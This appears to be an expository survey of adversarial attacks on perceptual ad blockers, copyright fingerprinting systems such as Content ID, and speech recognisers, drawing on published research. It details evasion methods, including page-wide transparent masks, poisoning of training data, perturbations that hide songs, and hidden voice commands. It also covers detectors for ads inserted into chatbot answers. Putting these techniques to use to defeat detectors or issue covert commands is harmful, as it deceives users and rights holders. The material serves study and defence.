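SIFT, an older computer-vision method, describes an image by keypoints such as corners and edges. It measures the distance from each keypoint to those of a stored logo, and counts a match only if the nearest is much closer than the second nearest. SIFT has no trained weights and its result is hard to differentiate, which rules out ordinary PGD. The researchers therefore defined a loss that falls as these two distances become more alike. They used many trial changes to estimate which direction lowers the loss, and altered the image in that direction until the keypoints no longer matched.

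The OCR uses a neural network, so attackers can use its gradients. Ad-Highlighter accepts an image if the OCR output is within four single-letter edits of "AdChoices". In one demonstration, the researchers altered a picture of the word "Sponsored" so that the software transcribed it as "8parisared", though a person could still read the original word.

These altered labels resemble CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The labels can work even though machines have become good at solving CAPTCHAs, because the attacker only has to fool one program, which is available to download, rather than solvers the attacker has never seen.

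Attackers have less room to alter small logos than large pictures, because there are fewer pixels over which the effects of tiny changes can add up. If the attack spreads an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 evenly over 2,500 pixel values, each value changes by 0.03, or nearly eight of 255 levels. For whole ads, changing each pixel by at most two levels was enough to defeat ResNet and Percival. When the team tried its images in Percival's modified browser, the browser hid two ordinary ads, showed the altered ad, and hid two plain boxes designed so that the network would classify them as ads.

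Storey and colleagues had expected publishers to distort labels the way CAPTCHAs distort text, but thought this would inconvenience readers. Readers can't see the adversarial perturbations, which undermines the legal argument for perceptual blocking. The law governs what people can recognise and leaves publishers free to choose among images that look alike. A perturbed ad still carries its label and readers can still recognise it, so the publisher breaks no disclosure rule.

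### One mask for any page

A publisher or ad company that attacks a page detector controls only part of the page. The publisher cannot change the ad, which loads in a frame from another company's server, because browsers prevent the page's scripts from altering the frame's contents. The ad company controls only the frame. Neither knows in advance what the other will show, and a large site has too many pages and ads to calculate a separate attack for each.

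Tramèr and colleagues solved both problems for the publisher with a nearly transparent picture that lies on top of the whole page, including the ad. Style rules let the reader's clicks pass through to the page below. To find a suitable picture, the researchers minimised this loss:

L(δ) = Σ max( conf_b − (τ − κ), 0 )

The sum runs over all 10,647 rectangles b that the detector proposes, and conf_b is the detector's confidence in rectangle b. The threshold τ is 0.5, and κ is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.1, for example, a rectangle with confidence 0.8 adds 0.4 to the loss, and one with confidence 0.3 adds nothing. The loss is zero only when every rectangle has confidence 0.4 or less, and then the detector reports no ads.

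The attack has to lower the confidence of all the rectangles together because many of them overlap the same ad. If it lowered only the highest-scoring rectangle's confidence, a neighbouring rectangle could take its place.

As with other universal perturbations, the researchers searched for one δ that lowered the total of this loss over 200 screenshots of news sites. A mask the size of the page would make a large file and fit only one screen resolution, so they calculated a 20-kilobyte tile and repeated it across the page. They tested it on the 20 screenshots described above, which shared no site or ad with the 200, and the detector missed every ad. In Chrome, the mask kept working when the reader scrolled or resized the window.

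The browser blends a layer that is 99% transparent with the page in fixed proportions:

new value = 0.99 × page value + 0.01 × mask value

The change is therefore 0.01 × (mask value − page value). Both values lie between 0 and 255, so no pixel moves by more than 2.55 levels. A white pixel (255) drops to 252.45 under a black part of the mask, while a mid-grey pixel (128) can move by at most 1.28. The detector shrinks each screenshot to 416 by 416 pixels, which still leaves more than half a million colour values. Small shifts in all of them can add up to a large shift in the detector's confidence.

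A blocker could look for full-page overlays and remove them, so the researchers also made a less conspicuous version for the BBC's site, a strip of 40 by 1,020 pixels in the white space just below the ad. The strip changes no pixel by more than three levels and leaves the ad alone, yet the detector missed the ad on every test page. One reason is that the detector had learned where ads usually sit on a news page more than what they look like. The team found that the pixels that most affected its output were mostly around the ads rather than in them.

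The ad blocker's reliance on an ad's surroundings also made the attack harder for an ad company. Because surroundings change from site to site, the researchers had difficulty finding a single perturbation for all ads on all sites. They settled for one that works on all ads on one site.

Masks of this kind do not affect Percival because, as Din and colleagues point out, it takes each image straight from the decoder, before the browser draws anything over it. The publisher's overlay therefore never reaches Percival, but the ad company can still alter the image Percival receives, because it supplies the file.

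### Fake ads that reveal a blocker

Many publishers try to detect visitors who block ads so that they can ask them to stop or deny them access to the article. They plant a fake ad and run a script that checks whether it has disappeared. Tramèr and colleagues cite a count in which about 30% of the 10,000 most popular sites used this method. To trigger a blocker that uses a filter list, the bait only needs a listed address or element name. A perceptual blocker reacts to appearance, so the bait has to look like an ad to the classifier while staying inconspicuous to the reader.

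The researchers reversed the loss so that the search raised the rectangles' confidence above the threshold. This produced a plain-looking page footer that set off the detector on 19 of 20 pages, even when the reader scrolled. A patch made for the header of the BBC's pages worked on all of them.

A perceptual blocker does not cancel any requests, so the server cannot detect it from missing requests. But if the blocker is an extension that removes an element from the page, the page's script can detect the change. Storey and colleagues built an extension that intercepts the script's queries about the page and returns the values that an unaltered page would give. It went undetected on 50 sites known to check for ad blockers.

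Tramèr and colleagues describe ways around this. For instance, the script can create a new frame, which comes with fresh copies of the browser's functions, and use those to check whether the old ones have been tampered with. It can also measure delays. They concede that a blocker inside the browser, such as Percival, has an easier task because it can paint over an ad on the screen without changing the page's elements.

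### Turning the blocker against its users

A blocker has more power over a page than anything in the page itself, because it can hide any element, whoever put it there. One Facebook user can exploit this to hide another user's post by uploading a picture. The detector, YOLOv3, uses the whole screenshot to decide on each rectangle, so a change in one place can create a rectangle in another. In the researchers' example, the attacker, Jerry, adjusts his picture until the detector is as confident as possible in a rectangle around a post by Tom. The blocker then hides Tom's post from any of its users whose page shows the post next to Jerry's picture. Facebook's rules about who may delete what don't prevent this, because the post is hidden in the reader's browser.

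Din and colleagues reject a claim that Percival has the same weakness. They say the supposedly harmless images in the test were an ad-like picture and an empty white one, both of which Percival blocks anyway. When they substituted ordinary stock photographs, Percival displayed them. Their explanation is convincing for Percival because its network receives one image at a time. The conference version of *AdVersarial* demonstrates the attack on the page detector.

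Ad-Highlighter also had the privilege of clicking on links, which it used to tell a real "Sponsored" label from an ordinary word. It simulated a click and checked whether the link led to Facebook's page about ads. Tramèr and colleagues published a Facebook post containing the address of a web page they had titled "Sponsored". Facebook automatically turned the address into a link with that title, and Ad-Highlighter clicked on it. An attacker who can make thousands of browsers open a chosen address could use them to overload a server, generate fraudulent ad clicks, or send requests that a website treats as the user's own.

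The test failed at the last step because Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow the kind of redirect Facebook uses for outgoing links. Facebook sends every outgoing click through Link Shim, a service that inspects the address before it redirects the browser. The researchers call this failure luck and note that Facebook could hide its own "Sponsored" links behind the same redirect.

Storey and colleagues had considered a related trap, in which a publisher tricks the blocker into clicking on ads and then accuses its makers of click fraud. They proposed that the blocker click only after it finds another sign of an ad, such as the AdChoices icon. Tramèr and colleagues answer that this doesn't help, because if the other sign is always right, the click is unnecessary, and if it is sometimes wrong, an attacker can imitate it and trigger the click.

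A publisher can also overload a blocker. One of the team's transparent masks filled the page with false detections, so on every test site the detector reported abnormally large ads or missed the real ones. The blocker must then either act on these results and break the page or ignore them and let the ads through. Against an element-based blocker, the publisher can add many dummy images. OCR took about 100 milliseconds per image in the researchers' tests, so 1,000 dummies would take the blocker about 100 seconds to process.

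Readers might blame the publisher for such a slow page, but at least one company was already willing to spoil its pages for people who block ads. Facebook had planted hidden "Sponsored" labels in ordinary posts, which made blockers hide those posts. A blocker could save time by skipping some elements, but publishers could then hide ads among the skipped elements. Percival, for example, ignores images smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.

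Tramèr and colleagues report no tests of the dummy images or of the last attack they describe, which poisons the training data. Sentinel collected screenshots from the public, so a contributor could have sent in doctored ones that train the network to overlook any ad with a certain mark. Anyone can propose a bad rule for EasyList too, but the volunteers can read the rule before they accept it, whereas nobody can inspect a neural network and tell what it learned from a particular screenshot. It is unknown whether Sentinel's checks would have caught the doctored screenshots.

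### Is the defender worse off?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that ad blockers cannot defeat these attacks just by using better models, because they work under nearly the worst conditions a visual classifier can face.

Publishers can download an ad blocker's model and take as long as they like to prepare their perturbations, whereas the blocker has to decide while the page loads. It also has to avoid both missing ads and flagging harmless content. If it lowers its threshold to catch disguised ads, it also flags more of the harmless patches that publishers plant to expose it. Even a reliable test for perturbations would not be enough, because a perturbed image could be either a disguised ad or one of these patches.

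The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data. It mainly protects against the kind of change used in training, such as small ℓ∞ perturbations, so a publisher can switch to another kind. Adversarial training also takes the developer much more effort than the publisher needs to create a new attack.

The researchers add that a blocker that combines a classifier with a filter list inherits the weaknesses of both. That holds for false triggers, since bait only has to set off one of the two, but it is less true of evasion, since an ad has to get past both. Adding even a weak classifier to a list therefore makes evasion harder.

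Din and colleagues replied by proposing to replace the model often. They fine-tuned a different network architecture, MobileNetV2, on their existing data in nine minutes on one graphics processor. The new network correctly classified all the adversarial examples that Tramèr and colleagues had made for Percival. Since the model is smaller than an average web page, browsers could download a new one often, and advertisers would have to create new adversarial examples each time.

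This result shows that perturbations computed for one network failed on another. The experiment did not test an adaptive attack, in which the advertiser downloads MobileNetV2 and runs PGD again. Nothing in it suggests that such an attack would fail, and Tramèr and colleagues think it would take less effort than retraining. Din and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker might find examples that fool several models at once, and claim only that frequent updates make evasion take more effort. On the published evidence, retraining protects the blocker for a time, and how long depends on how quickly advertisers automate their own updates.

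### What became of these blockers

The later history of the projects partly supports the pessimistic view. In a post in its *Project Moonshot* series, eyeo, the German company that owns Adblock Plus, reports that it tried detecting ads in screenshots with YOLO and SIFT, then dropped the idea. The post doesn't name Sentinel, but the method is Sentinel's. eyeo lists four problems with it. Such a system was easy to evade, and the post refers to the adversarial research on the subject. The models were too heavy to run in a browser in real time. The same pictures can appear in ads and in ordinary content. Finally, collecting screenshots became a large data problem in itself.

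Only the first of these has to do with attacks. Even without adversarial examples, Sentinel's approach might well have failed because of its size and because an ad on Facebook can look just like a post. Percival solved the size problem, but its Facebook results show that it did not solve the problem of ads that look like posts.

The company then went back to analysing the page's code. Another post in eyeo's *Project Moonshot* series describes training data that includes page structure, text and styling, but no images or videos. In July 2022, eyeo (2022) announced that it had deployed such models, which it described as the first commercial use of machine learning to detect ads. It claimed that they were harder to circumvent than classic filters but gave no measurements to support this. Models of this kind are open to the same attacks as other code-based classifiers, such as AdGraph.

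A year later, eyeo's *AI engineering the future of ad filtering* reported that networks that treat the page's code as a graph had outperformed computer vision. Most of the work had gone into delivering the models to users within the browser stores' file-size limits and Manifest V3's new restrictions. The company also had to watch for sites that evaded its models and needed a procedure for withdrawing a model that had stopped working.

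The deployment may not have lasted. The eyeo documentation page *hide-if-classifies* describes a filter that hides an element when a machine-learning model classifies it as an ad, and the 2022 models probably reached users through this filter. eyeo's compatibility list, *Snippets support by platform*, now marks the filter as unsupported, deprecated and removed, with a note that it needs a background component. This suggests that the filter was removed because it was difficult to deliver, rather than because publishers defeated it. eyeo's *Conditional Hiding Snippets* still includes a much simpler perceptual filter that hides an element if it contains a given image.

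Percival began as a research project, and Din and colleagues published its code and models. Brave, one of the two browsers they built it into, still relies mainly on filter lists. So none of the three projects has tested whether a widely used visual blocker could withstand perturbation attacks by advertisers.

### Ads in radio streams and chatbot answers

A filter list can't pick out the ads in a radio stream, because the station sends speech, music and ads together from one address. AdblockRadio, an open-source radio player, instead detects ads by their sound, then turns down the volume or changes the station. It cuts the stream into four-second windows and computes Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients for each. A neural network then classifies each window as speech, music or an ad, and the program merges neighbouring windows of the same class.

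Every step up to the network's output is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues could run PGD directly on the ads' sound samples to lower the network's confidence that they were ads. All the ads in AdblockRadio's demonstration podcast, the only one they tried, then escaped detection. The added noise was 37 decibels below the signal, or about one seventieth of its amplitude, and the researchers describe it as nearly inaudible. Unlike a web publisher, a radio station can't run a script on the listener's device to find out who is blocking its ads.

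An ad inside a chatbot's answer gives a blocker even fewer clues. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) studied answers in which a language model has inserted a product recommendation into otherwise ordinary text. As of January 2026, they knew of no public collection of real ads of this kind, so they used artificial ones. Their training data came from a set of 44,727 answers that four search services with chatbots gave to questions with a commercial slant, such as requests for travel deals. Language models had inserted ads into 13,996 of these answers.

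The researchers trained detectors on this set and then tried to evade them, as an advertiser might. They took four styles of advertising from marketing research. An ad can be overt, openly praising the product, or covert, for instance naming it as one option among several. Either kind can appeal to reason, with facts such as price or battery life, or to emotion. The researchers created nine further test sets by rewriting the 1,904 ads in the test data in new styles, with new language models, or both.

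Some detectors used entity recognition, a technique for marking names and similar items in text, to mark exactly which words form the ad. They found most ads and remained largely reliable when the style changed. Smaller models, such as random forests, were brittle under the same changes, but they are the practical choice for a blocker that has to run on ordinary phones and laptops.

The test is milder than those on web pages because the simulated advertiser only picks a different style and does not query the detector or use its gradients. A real advertiser could have a language model write many versions of an ad and publish one that the blocker misses. Every version would read naturally, so the advertiser wouldn't need to hide a perturbation.

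Locating an ad also requires it to be separate from the surrounding content. Heineking and colleagues describe a proposal by Dütting and colleagues in which advertisers bid to influence each word of a language model's answer, with higher bids shifting the word probabilities further in the advertiser's favour. The text would favour a product throughout, leaving no separate passage for a blocker to remove.

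## Copyright detectors that match fingerprints

A copyright detector looks only for copies of particular recordings and videos. This is a narrower task than that of an ad blocker, which has to recognise ads it has never encountered. Rights holders, such as record companies and film studios, supply reference files, and the detector reduces each one to a fingerprint, a compact set of features. It computes a fingerprint for every upload in the same way and searches the reference fingerprints for a match.

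When YouTube's Content ID finds a match, it applies a policy the rights holder chose in advance. *YouTube vs. Fair Use*, a post on Jeff Atwood's blog Coding Horror, lists three such policies: block the video, leave it up and report its viewing figures to the rights holder, or leave it up with ads. *Out of Tune*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, puts the number of copyright claims at over 950 million a year.

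Content ID's workings are secret, so anyone who wants to study an attack needs to start from a published method. Saadatpanah and colleagues chose the method behind Shazam, a service that identifies a song from a short phone recording.

### From a song to a list of hashes

In *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003), Wang explains how Shazam's fingerprints work. They had to identify a song even when it was played in a noisy room, picked up by a small microphone and compressed for a phone call, and the server had to find it among nearly two million tracks.

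The software first computes a spectrogram, then finds its peaks, which are points stronger than all their neighbours. It keeps each peak's time and frequency but not its strength. Noise rarely drowns out the peaks because they are the strongest points. Turning up the treble doesn't remove them either, since it raises a peak and its neighbours together. This reduces the song to a sparse set of points, which Wang compares to a star field.

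A single peak does little to identify a song, because almost every song has a peak at any given frequency at some point. The software therefore pairs each peak with several others nearby. Each pair gives a hash made up of the two frequencies and the time between them. For example, a peak at 1,000 Hz followed half a second later by one at 1,400 Hz gives the hash (1,000 Hz, 1,400 Hz, 0.5 s). With 10 bits for each of the three numbers, there are about a billion possible hashes. The hash doesn't include the time since the start of the song, so a passage gives the same hashes wherever the recording begins. The library stores that time with the hash, along with the name of the track.

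Pairing has a cost, because a hash survives only if both of its peaks do. If each peak survives with probability p, a hash survives with probability of about p². Pairing each peak with F others makes up for most of this. The chance that a peak survives along with at least one of its partners is

p × [1 − (1 − p)^F]

For p = 0.5 and F = 10 this is 0.4995, almost the same as the 0.5 for the peak alone. Wang estimates that pairing each peak with ten others takes about ten times the storage and makes the search about 10,000 times faster.

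### Lookup and threshold

To identify a sample, the server looks up each of its hashes in the library. Many hashes also occur in the wrong songs by chance, so the server uses timing to pick out the real matches. Suppose one hash occurs at 2.0 seconds in the sample, at 62.0 seconds in song A and at 17.5 seconds in song B. Another occurs at 3.1 seconds in the sample, at 63.1 seconds in song A and at 140 seconds in song C. Both hashes occur 60 seconds later in song A than in the sample, as they should if the sample starts one minute into that song. For each song, the server counts how many hashes share each time difference, and the highest count is the song's score.

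A true match can therefore stand out even when most of the hashes are gone. In Wang's experience, 1–2% of the hashes from a badly degraded 15-second sample could be enough.

The server reports a match only if the score exceeds a threshold. Wang sets the threshold by collecting the scores of wrong songs, estimating the likely highest score of any wrong song in the library, and choosing an acceptable rate of false matches, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. A lower rate requires a higher threshold, so the server misses more true matches.

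Wang tested the method on 250 samples against a library of 10,000 popular tracks, adding noise from a crowded pub. It still recognised half of the 15-second samples when the noise was 9 dB stronger than the music, or about eight times as powerful. For 5-second samples, it reached that rate with noise 3 dB stronger than the music. When the samples were also compressed as in a phone call, the noise had to be roughly 6 or 7 dB weaker to reach the same rate.

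The method recognises recordings rather than compositions. Wang doesn't expect it to match a concert performance with the studio version, and it can tell apart two performances by the same artist that people can hardly distinguish. If two songs play at once, it can identify both.

### Why copyright detectors might be easy targets

Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that copyright detectors are more exposed than most classifiers, and give three reasons.

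An uploader sends a song as a file, so an altered song reaches the server intact, whereas an altered road sign has to fool a car's camera at different distances and in different light.

Most uploads also contain nothing that the detector should flag. A phone app that names songs can guess when it is unsure because a wrong title does little harm, but a wrong guess by a copyright detector can block or claim someone's own work. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless uploads, 1,000 people have reason to complain. The operator therefore has to set a high threshold for a match, and the higher it is, the less an attacker has to change to avoid detection.

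Their remaining reason is that the library holds a huge number of works, many of them similar. Image classifiers are easiest to fool when distinguishing many similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and Saadatpanah and colleagues suggest that copyright detectors may have the same problem. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because Wang's method easily separates near-identical performances. An uploader also only needs the song's score to fall below the threshold, which doesn't require the detector to mistake it for another song.

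### The fingerprint as a neural network

Shazam's method contains no trained network, so an attacker has no obvious gradient to follow. Saadatpanah and colleagues solved this problem by rebuilding a simple version of the method from the parts of a convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation at every position of its input.

The first layer smooths the sound by averaging each sample with its neighbours. The researchers added this layer, which Shazam doesn't have, to remove jagged, very fast changes, which might fool their own model but are unlikely to fool anyone else's. The second layer multiplies short stretches of sound by waves of different frequencies to produce the spectrogram.

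A third step, max pooling, finds the peaks. It replaces each value with the largest value in the window around it, and a point is a peak if its value stays the same. For example, if five neighbouring strengths are 2, 5, 3, 1 and 4, and the window reaches one place to each side, max pooling gives 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. Only the second and fifth values are unchanged, so those are the peaks. The resulting map of peaks is the fingerprint. The researchers could now compute how a change to any sound sample would affect the spectrogram around each peak.

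### Moving the peaks far enough

The attack also needs a loss that measures how well the altered song still matches the original. The simplest loss adds up the strengths of all the peaks the two share. Lowering it works extremely well on the researchers' own model, but the altered songs rarely fool other systems.

The search favours the smallest change that lowers the loss. In the row 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, reducing the 5 to 3.9 and raising the 3 to 4.0 moves the peak by one place. The model no longer detects a peak in the old position, so the loss drops. Another detector may divide time and frequency a little differently, and the old and new positions may then fall into the same cell, in which case the attack could fail.

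Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore wrote a loss that is only satisfied when a peak moves well away:

J = Σ max( c − (A − B), 0 )

The sum runs over the positions of the original song's peaks. For each position, A is the altered song's greatest strength within a wide window, B is its greatest strength within a narrow one, and c is a safety margin. Suppose c is 1 and the original peak has strength 5. Before the attack, the peak is the strongest point in both windows, so A − B is 0 and the position adds 1 to the loss. If the peak moves slightly but stays inside the narrow window, A still equals B and the position still adds 1. If the attack lowers the greatest strength in the narrow window to 3 while the strongest point in the wide window has strength 4.5, then A − B is 1.5, which is more than c, and the position adds nothing.

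The maximum is also a problem because its gradient depends only on the largest value. The researchers replaced it with a weighted average that strongly favours large values, so that every point in the window has some influence on the gradient. For the values 1 and 3, such an average might be 2.76 rather than 3. With this loss, they ran projected gradient descent on the sound samples under a fixed ℓ∞ limit.

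The perturbations can sound unnatural, so the researchers also made a "remix" version, which adds a second term to the loss that rewards the altered song for having peaks where another song has them. Two sounds played together keep most of the peaks of each, so the result is closer to a mixture of two pieces of music than to music with noise. Adding another song would not be enough, because Wang's method can identify both songs in a mixture, so the remix version keeps the first term, which removes the original song's peaks.

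### Results on the researchers' own model

In the white-box test, Saadatpanah and colleagues used the simple loss and measured how many of the original hashes disappeared. Removing 90% of them required a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.012, where the song's samples lie between 0 and 1. Removing 95% required 0.023, and 99% required 0.038. They describe the changes as unnoticeable.

These percentages are not evasion rates. The project's web page, the University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems*, notes that the number of hashes a detector needs depends on how its developers balance missed songs against false matches. If 1–2% of the hashes can be enough, as Wang found, a detector might still recognise a song that has lost 95% of them. Only the strongest of the three perturbations comes near the point where Shazam's method should fail.

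### AudioTag and Content ID

The researchers then used their model as a substitute for two services whose workings they didn't know, and tested the altered songs on both. One of the services, AudioTag, advertises that it copes with noise, distortion and changes of speed. Both services recognised the unaltered clips. The researchers measured how strong the perturbation and random noise each had to be to hide a song.

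| Service and measure | Designed perturbation | Remix version | Random noise | Random noise compared with designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag, ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 12.0 dB stronger |
| AudioTag, ℓ2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 9.5 dB stronger |
| Content ID, ℓ∞ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 10.1 dB stronger |
| Content ID, ℓ2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 8.7 dB stronger |

The last column uses the formula 20 · log₁₀(random / designed), so 0.12 against 0.03 gives 20 · log₁₀(4), or about 12 dB. The paper reports ℓ2 values smaller than its ℓ∞ values, which is impossible for an ordinary ℓ2 norm, so they must be an average, probably the root mean square change per sample. The ℓ2 values are a better guide to loudness than the ℓ∞ values, which record only the largest change.

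A designed perturbation could therefore be roughly 9 to 12 dB weaker than random noise and have the same effect. But fooling the services took much stronger perturbations than fooling the researchers' own model. Judged by the ℓ2 values, the perturbation that hid songs from AudioTag was about 10 dB stronger than the one that removed 99% of the hashes in the white-box test, and the one for Content ID was about 21 dB stronger.

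The same figures help to explain why Content ID was the harder target. By the ℓ∞ values, it took a designed perturbation 10.5 dB stronger than AudioTag did. The University of Maryland's page attributes the larger changes needed for commercial services to the difference between the substitute model and the services' own models, which probably use neural networks. But Content ID also withstood 8.5 dB more random noise than AudioTag, and random noise doesn't depend on a substitute. Most of the gap between the two services therefore seems to come from Content ID's greater tolerance of noise in general, and only about 2 dB from a poorer fit between the substitute and Content ID's model.

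The loudness of the perturbations relative to the music is harder to determine. If silence lies at the middle of the scale and the song uses the full range, the song's loudest swing is 0.5. The perturbation then peaks about 24 dB below the song's peak for AudioTag and 14 dB below it for Content ID. On these assumptions, the Content ID perturbation was louder than nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for speech. Saadatpanah and colleagues call it "quite noticeable", but say the AudioTag change is not easy to notice.

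### How much the tests can support

The number of songs tested is a weak point. In the 2019 version of their paper, Saadatpanah and colleagues tested 30-second clips of two songs, "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" by Stevie Wonder and "Tik Tok" by Kesha. The 2020 conference version uses clips from a collection of Billboard hits from the previous ten years. At the strengths in the table, the attack evaded AudioTag on 90% of the songs and Content ID on 67%. The paper doesn't give the size of the collection, and 67% is much weaker evidence if the collection held a few songs than if it held hundreds. Both versions print the same norms, apparently because the researchers kept their settings and counted how many of the new songs evaded detection. Since the success rates differ, the table understates how much harder Content ID was to evade.

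The researchers did not run a listening study. "Unnoticeable" and "quite noticeable" are their own impressions, though they published sample recordings so that others could judge. A 30-second clip is also easier to hide from a detector than a whole song. In Wang's noise tests, a sample three times as long could still be recognised with about 6 dB more noise, because more hashes survived. A four-minute song gives the detector eight times as much material as these clips did, and the attack would have to work on nearly all of it.

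Other limits suggest that a better attack was possible. Saadatpanah and colleagues stress that none of them is an expert in audio. They didn't exploit the ways human hearing overlooks some sounds, or adjust their perturbations according to the services' responses. The results show that a crude attack could hide some clips from Content ID in 2019, though it made them sound worse, but not how small the perturbation could have been. The researchers notified the companies before publication and recommended adversarial training as a defence, but didn't test it.

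Bechtold and colleagues have since studied Content ID on a much larger scale by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. They examined how accurately it treats different types of copyrighted work, rather than how well it withstands deliberate alterations. They describe the underlying technology as advanced.

### Eighty-two versions of one song

Content ID had faced a simpler test ten years earlier. After YouTube took down Scott Smitelli's parody of a car commercial because it contained an unlicensed song, he set out to learn what the detector could recognise. He uploaded 82 altered versions of "I Know What Boys Like" by The Waitresses, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published his conclusions. Benedetto's *Analyzing YouTube's Audio Fingerprinter* brought the tests to a wider audience in April 2009.

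Content ID still recognised the song after changes in volume, even when they left it almost inaudible or badly distorted. Background noise hid the song only above what Smitelli measured as 45%, a level that drowned out the music. Pitch and tempo had to change by about 5% before Content ID consistently missed the song. Boing Boing's *HOWTO sneak Hitler onto YouTube* (2010) adds that playing the song backwards also worked, but removing everything except the vocals did not.

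The pitch result makes sense for any fingerprint that records frequencies. Raising the pitch by 5% moves a peak at 1,000 Hz to 1,050 Hz. Wang's tests used sound with frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, and dividing that range into 1,024 bands makes each about 4 Hz wide. The peak would move by about 13 bands, and every hash containing it would change. Even a 1% change would move it by two or three bands. Changing the tempo instead disrupts the timing of the matches. After 15 seconds, a recording that runs 5% fast is three quarters of a second ahead of the original, so the matching hashes no longer share one time difference.

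Shazam's published method should thus fail well before 5%, which suggests that Content ID used a different method or made additional allowances. In a comment under Atwood's post *YouTube vs. Fair Use*, Smitelli says a YouTube employee told him that the audio matching came from Audible Magic and that Google had built the video matching itself. This account is second-hand and concerns the system of that time, but it fits Audible Magic's description of its products. Audible Magic's *Speeding up…* (2024) says that the company designed its standard matcher to handle pitch and speed changes of a few percent, and that a separate service, Broad Spectrum, handles larger ones. One of its examples is a Weezer song that someone had raised by a semitone, or 5.9%, so that guitarists could play along without retuning. If the company's claims are right, Broad Spectrum would catch such a recording, but the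 post is marketing and the claims need independent tests.

Smitelli also found shortcuts in the detector. Content ID missed the song when he silenced its first 30 seconds, but detected it when he kept only those 30 seconds. He concluded that the library held a fingerprint of only that song's opening, but didn't know whether this was true of other songs. Content ID also seemed to combine the left and right channels into one before matching. When the two channels partly cancel if added together, the detector receives a much weaker or different signal, though a listener with two loudspeakers still hears the music.

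The tests have obvious weaknesses, since they used one song and most of the alterations were plain to hear. A few results were also hard to explain. For example, Content ID recognised the song in camcorder recordings made 5 and 31 feet from the loudspeaker but not in one made at 12 feet. Smitelli warned a year and a half later that YouTube might have changed the system. Both his uploads and the 2019 attack hid a song from Content ID by making changes people could hear. Smitelli needed no model or gradient, because he could keep uploading altered versions and typically got a result within minutes.

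### Fingerprints that a network learns

A detector can also use a neural network to produce the fingerprint, instead of looking for peaks. The fingerprint is then a list of numbers, and developers train the network to give similar lists to a recording and a degraded copy of it, and different lists to different recordings. If g is the network, x an upload and y a protected song, the two recordings match when the distance between their fingerprints, ‖g(x) − g(y)‖, is below a threshold.

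Such a fingerprint is easier to attack for someone who has the network, because it is differentiable from start to finish. The attacker can run projected gradient descent directly on the distance between fingerprints, without rebuilding the method first. They can increase the distance to hide a protected song or decrease it to make a harmless recording match one, although playing the protected music is a simpler way to cause a false trigger.

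Saadatpanah and colleagues conclude that learned fingerprints are immediately vulnerable to standard attacks, even when developers have trained the network on common distortions such as noise, added borders and mirror images. Such training teaches a network to ignore the changes its developers thought of, but an attacker can use the network's gradient to find others. The argument is plausible, since ad classifiers with ordinary training failed in this way, but they did not test a learned fingerprint.

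However, an outsider doesn't have Content ID's network. Saadatpanah and colleagues think commercial detectors probably use trained networks. If so, their results show that an outsider with a crude substitute has to make audible changes to fool one. Secrecy would then be part of the detector's protection, and a leak of the network could remove that protection. The researchers reported their white-box results partly to show what an attacker could do if a detector's details became public.

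### Matching video

Video gives a detector more to compare. Atwood uploaded a 90-second clip from the middle of a film that was not a major hit. His editing software had cropped it oddly, but YouTube identified it within an hour. The system compares every moment of an upload with every moment of a reference file, according to a YouTube talk quoted by Coding Horror. It can therefore match a copy that contains only part of the original, runs in slow motion or has poor picture and sound.

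According to Smitelli, the audio and video detectors worked independently. Someone uploading a film would then have to evade both, while someone uploading a song over a blank screen would have to evade only the audio detector.

Smitelli reports that users could once get past the video detector by mirroring the picture or inverting its colours. The YouTube employee he spoke to knew about mirroring and said that rights holders had complained. YouTube didn't fix the problem because mirroring took users too much effort and nobody wanted to watch a mirrored film. YouTube was thus relying on lost quality as a defence, much as Storey and colleagues did for ad labels. An adversarial perturbation that didn't spoil the video would get around this defence.

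Saadatpanah and colleagues describe one published design whose fingerprint records which objects enter and leave the picture and in what order. It relies on an object detector, the same kind of network that Tramèr and colleagues fooled with a nearly transparent mask over a web page. Other researchers have altered pictures so that object detectors miss real objects or report ones that aren't there. An attacker could in principle use such changes to alter the fingerprint. The perturbation would have to keep working from frame to frame, and Saadatpanah and colleagues did not try this attack on a video detector.

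## Commands that people hear as noise

A hidden voice command is a sound that a speech recogniser takes as a command but people nearby hear only as noise. An attacker might play one through a lift's loudspeaker to make passengers' phones open a harmful web page or text a paid number. Someone who hides a song from Content ID has the opposite aim, and wants people to recognise the music while the system misses it. A hidden command doesn't have to resemble any existing recording, so the attacker can discard every part of the speech that the recogniser doesn't use.

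### From sound to words

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical recogniser of the time as a chain of four stages. Pre-processing removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice and sections too quiet to be speech. Feature extraction turns each short frame of sound into a few numbers, usually Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. A model then matches these numbers to speech sounds and words, and a final stage ranks the candidate texts, for example by their grammar.

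CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, starts a new frame of audio every 10 milliseconds and computes 13 coefficients for it. It subtracts a running average from each coefficient and appends measures of how the coefficients are changing, which makes 39 numbers per frame. Sphinx divides each phoneme, or speech sound, into three states (beginning, middle and end), each lasting one or more frames. An acoustic model estimates how likely each state is to produce the 39 numbers. A decoder then searches for the most likely sequence of states that forms words in Sphinx's dictionary.

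Many recognisers of this kind also use a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is in the first place. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KenKu*, write the choice as

W* = argmax P(X | W) · P(W)

where X stands for the features and W for a sequence of words. The acoustic model supplies the first factor and the language model the second, and the recogniser picks the words with the largest product. Carlini and colleagues ran Sphinx without a language model. When they played it a command to text 12345, it often wrote "three for five", because "for" and "four" sound the same.

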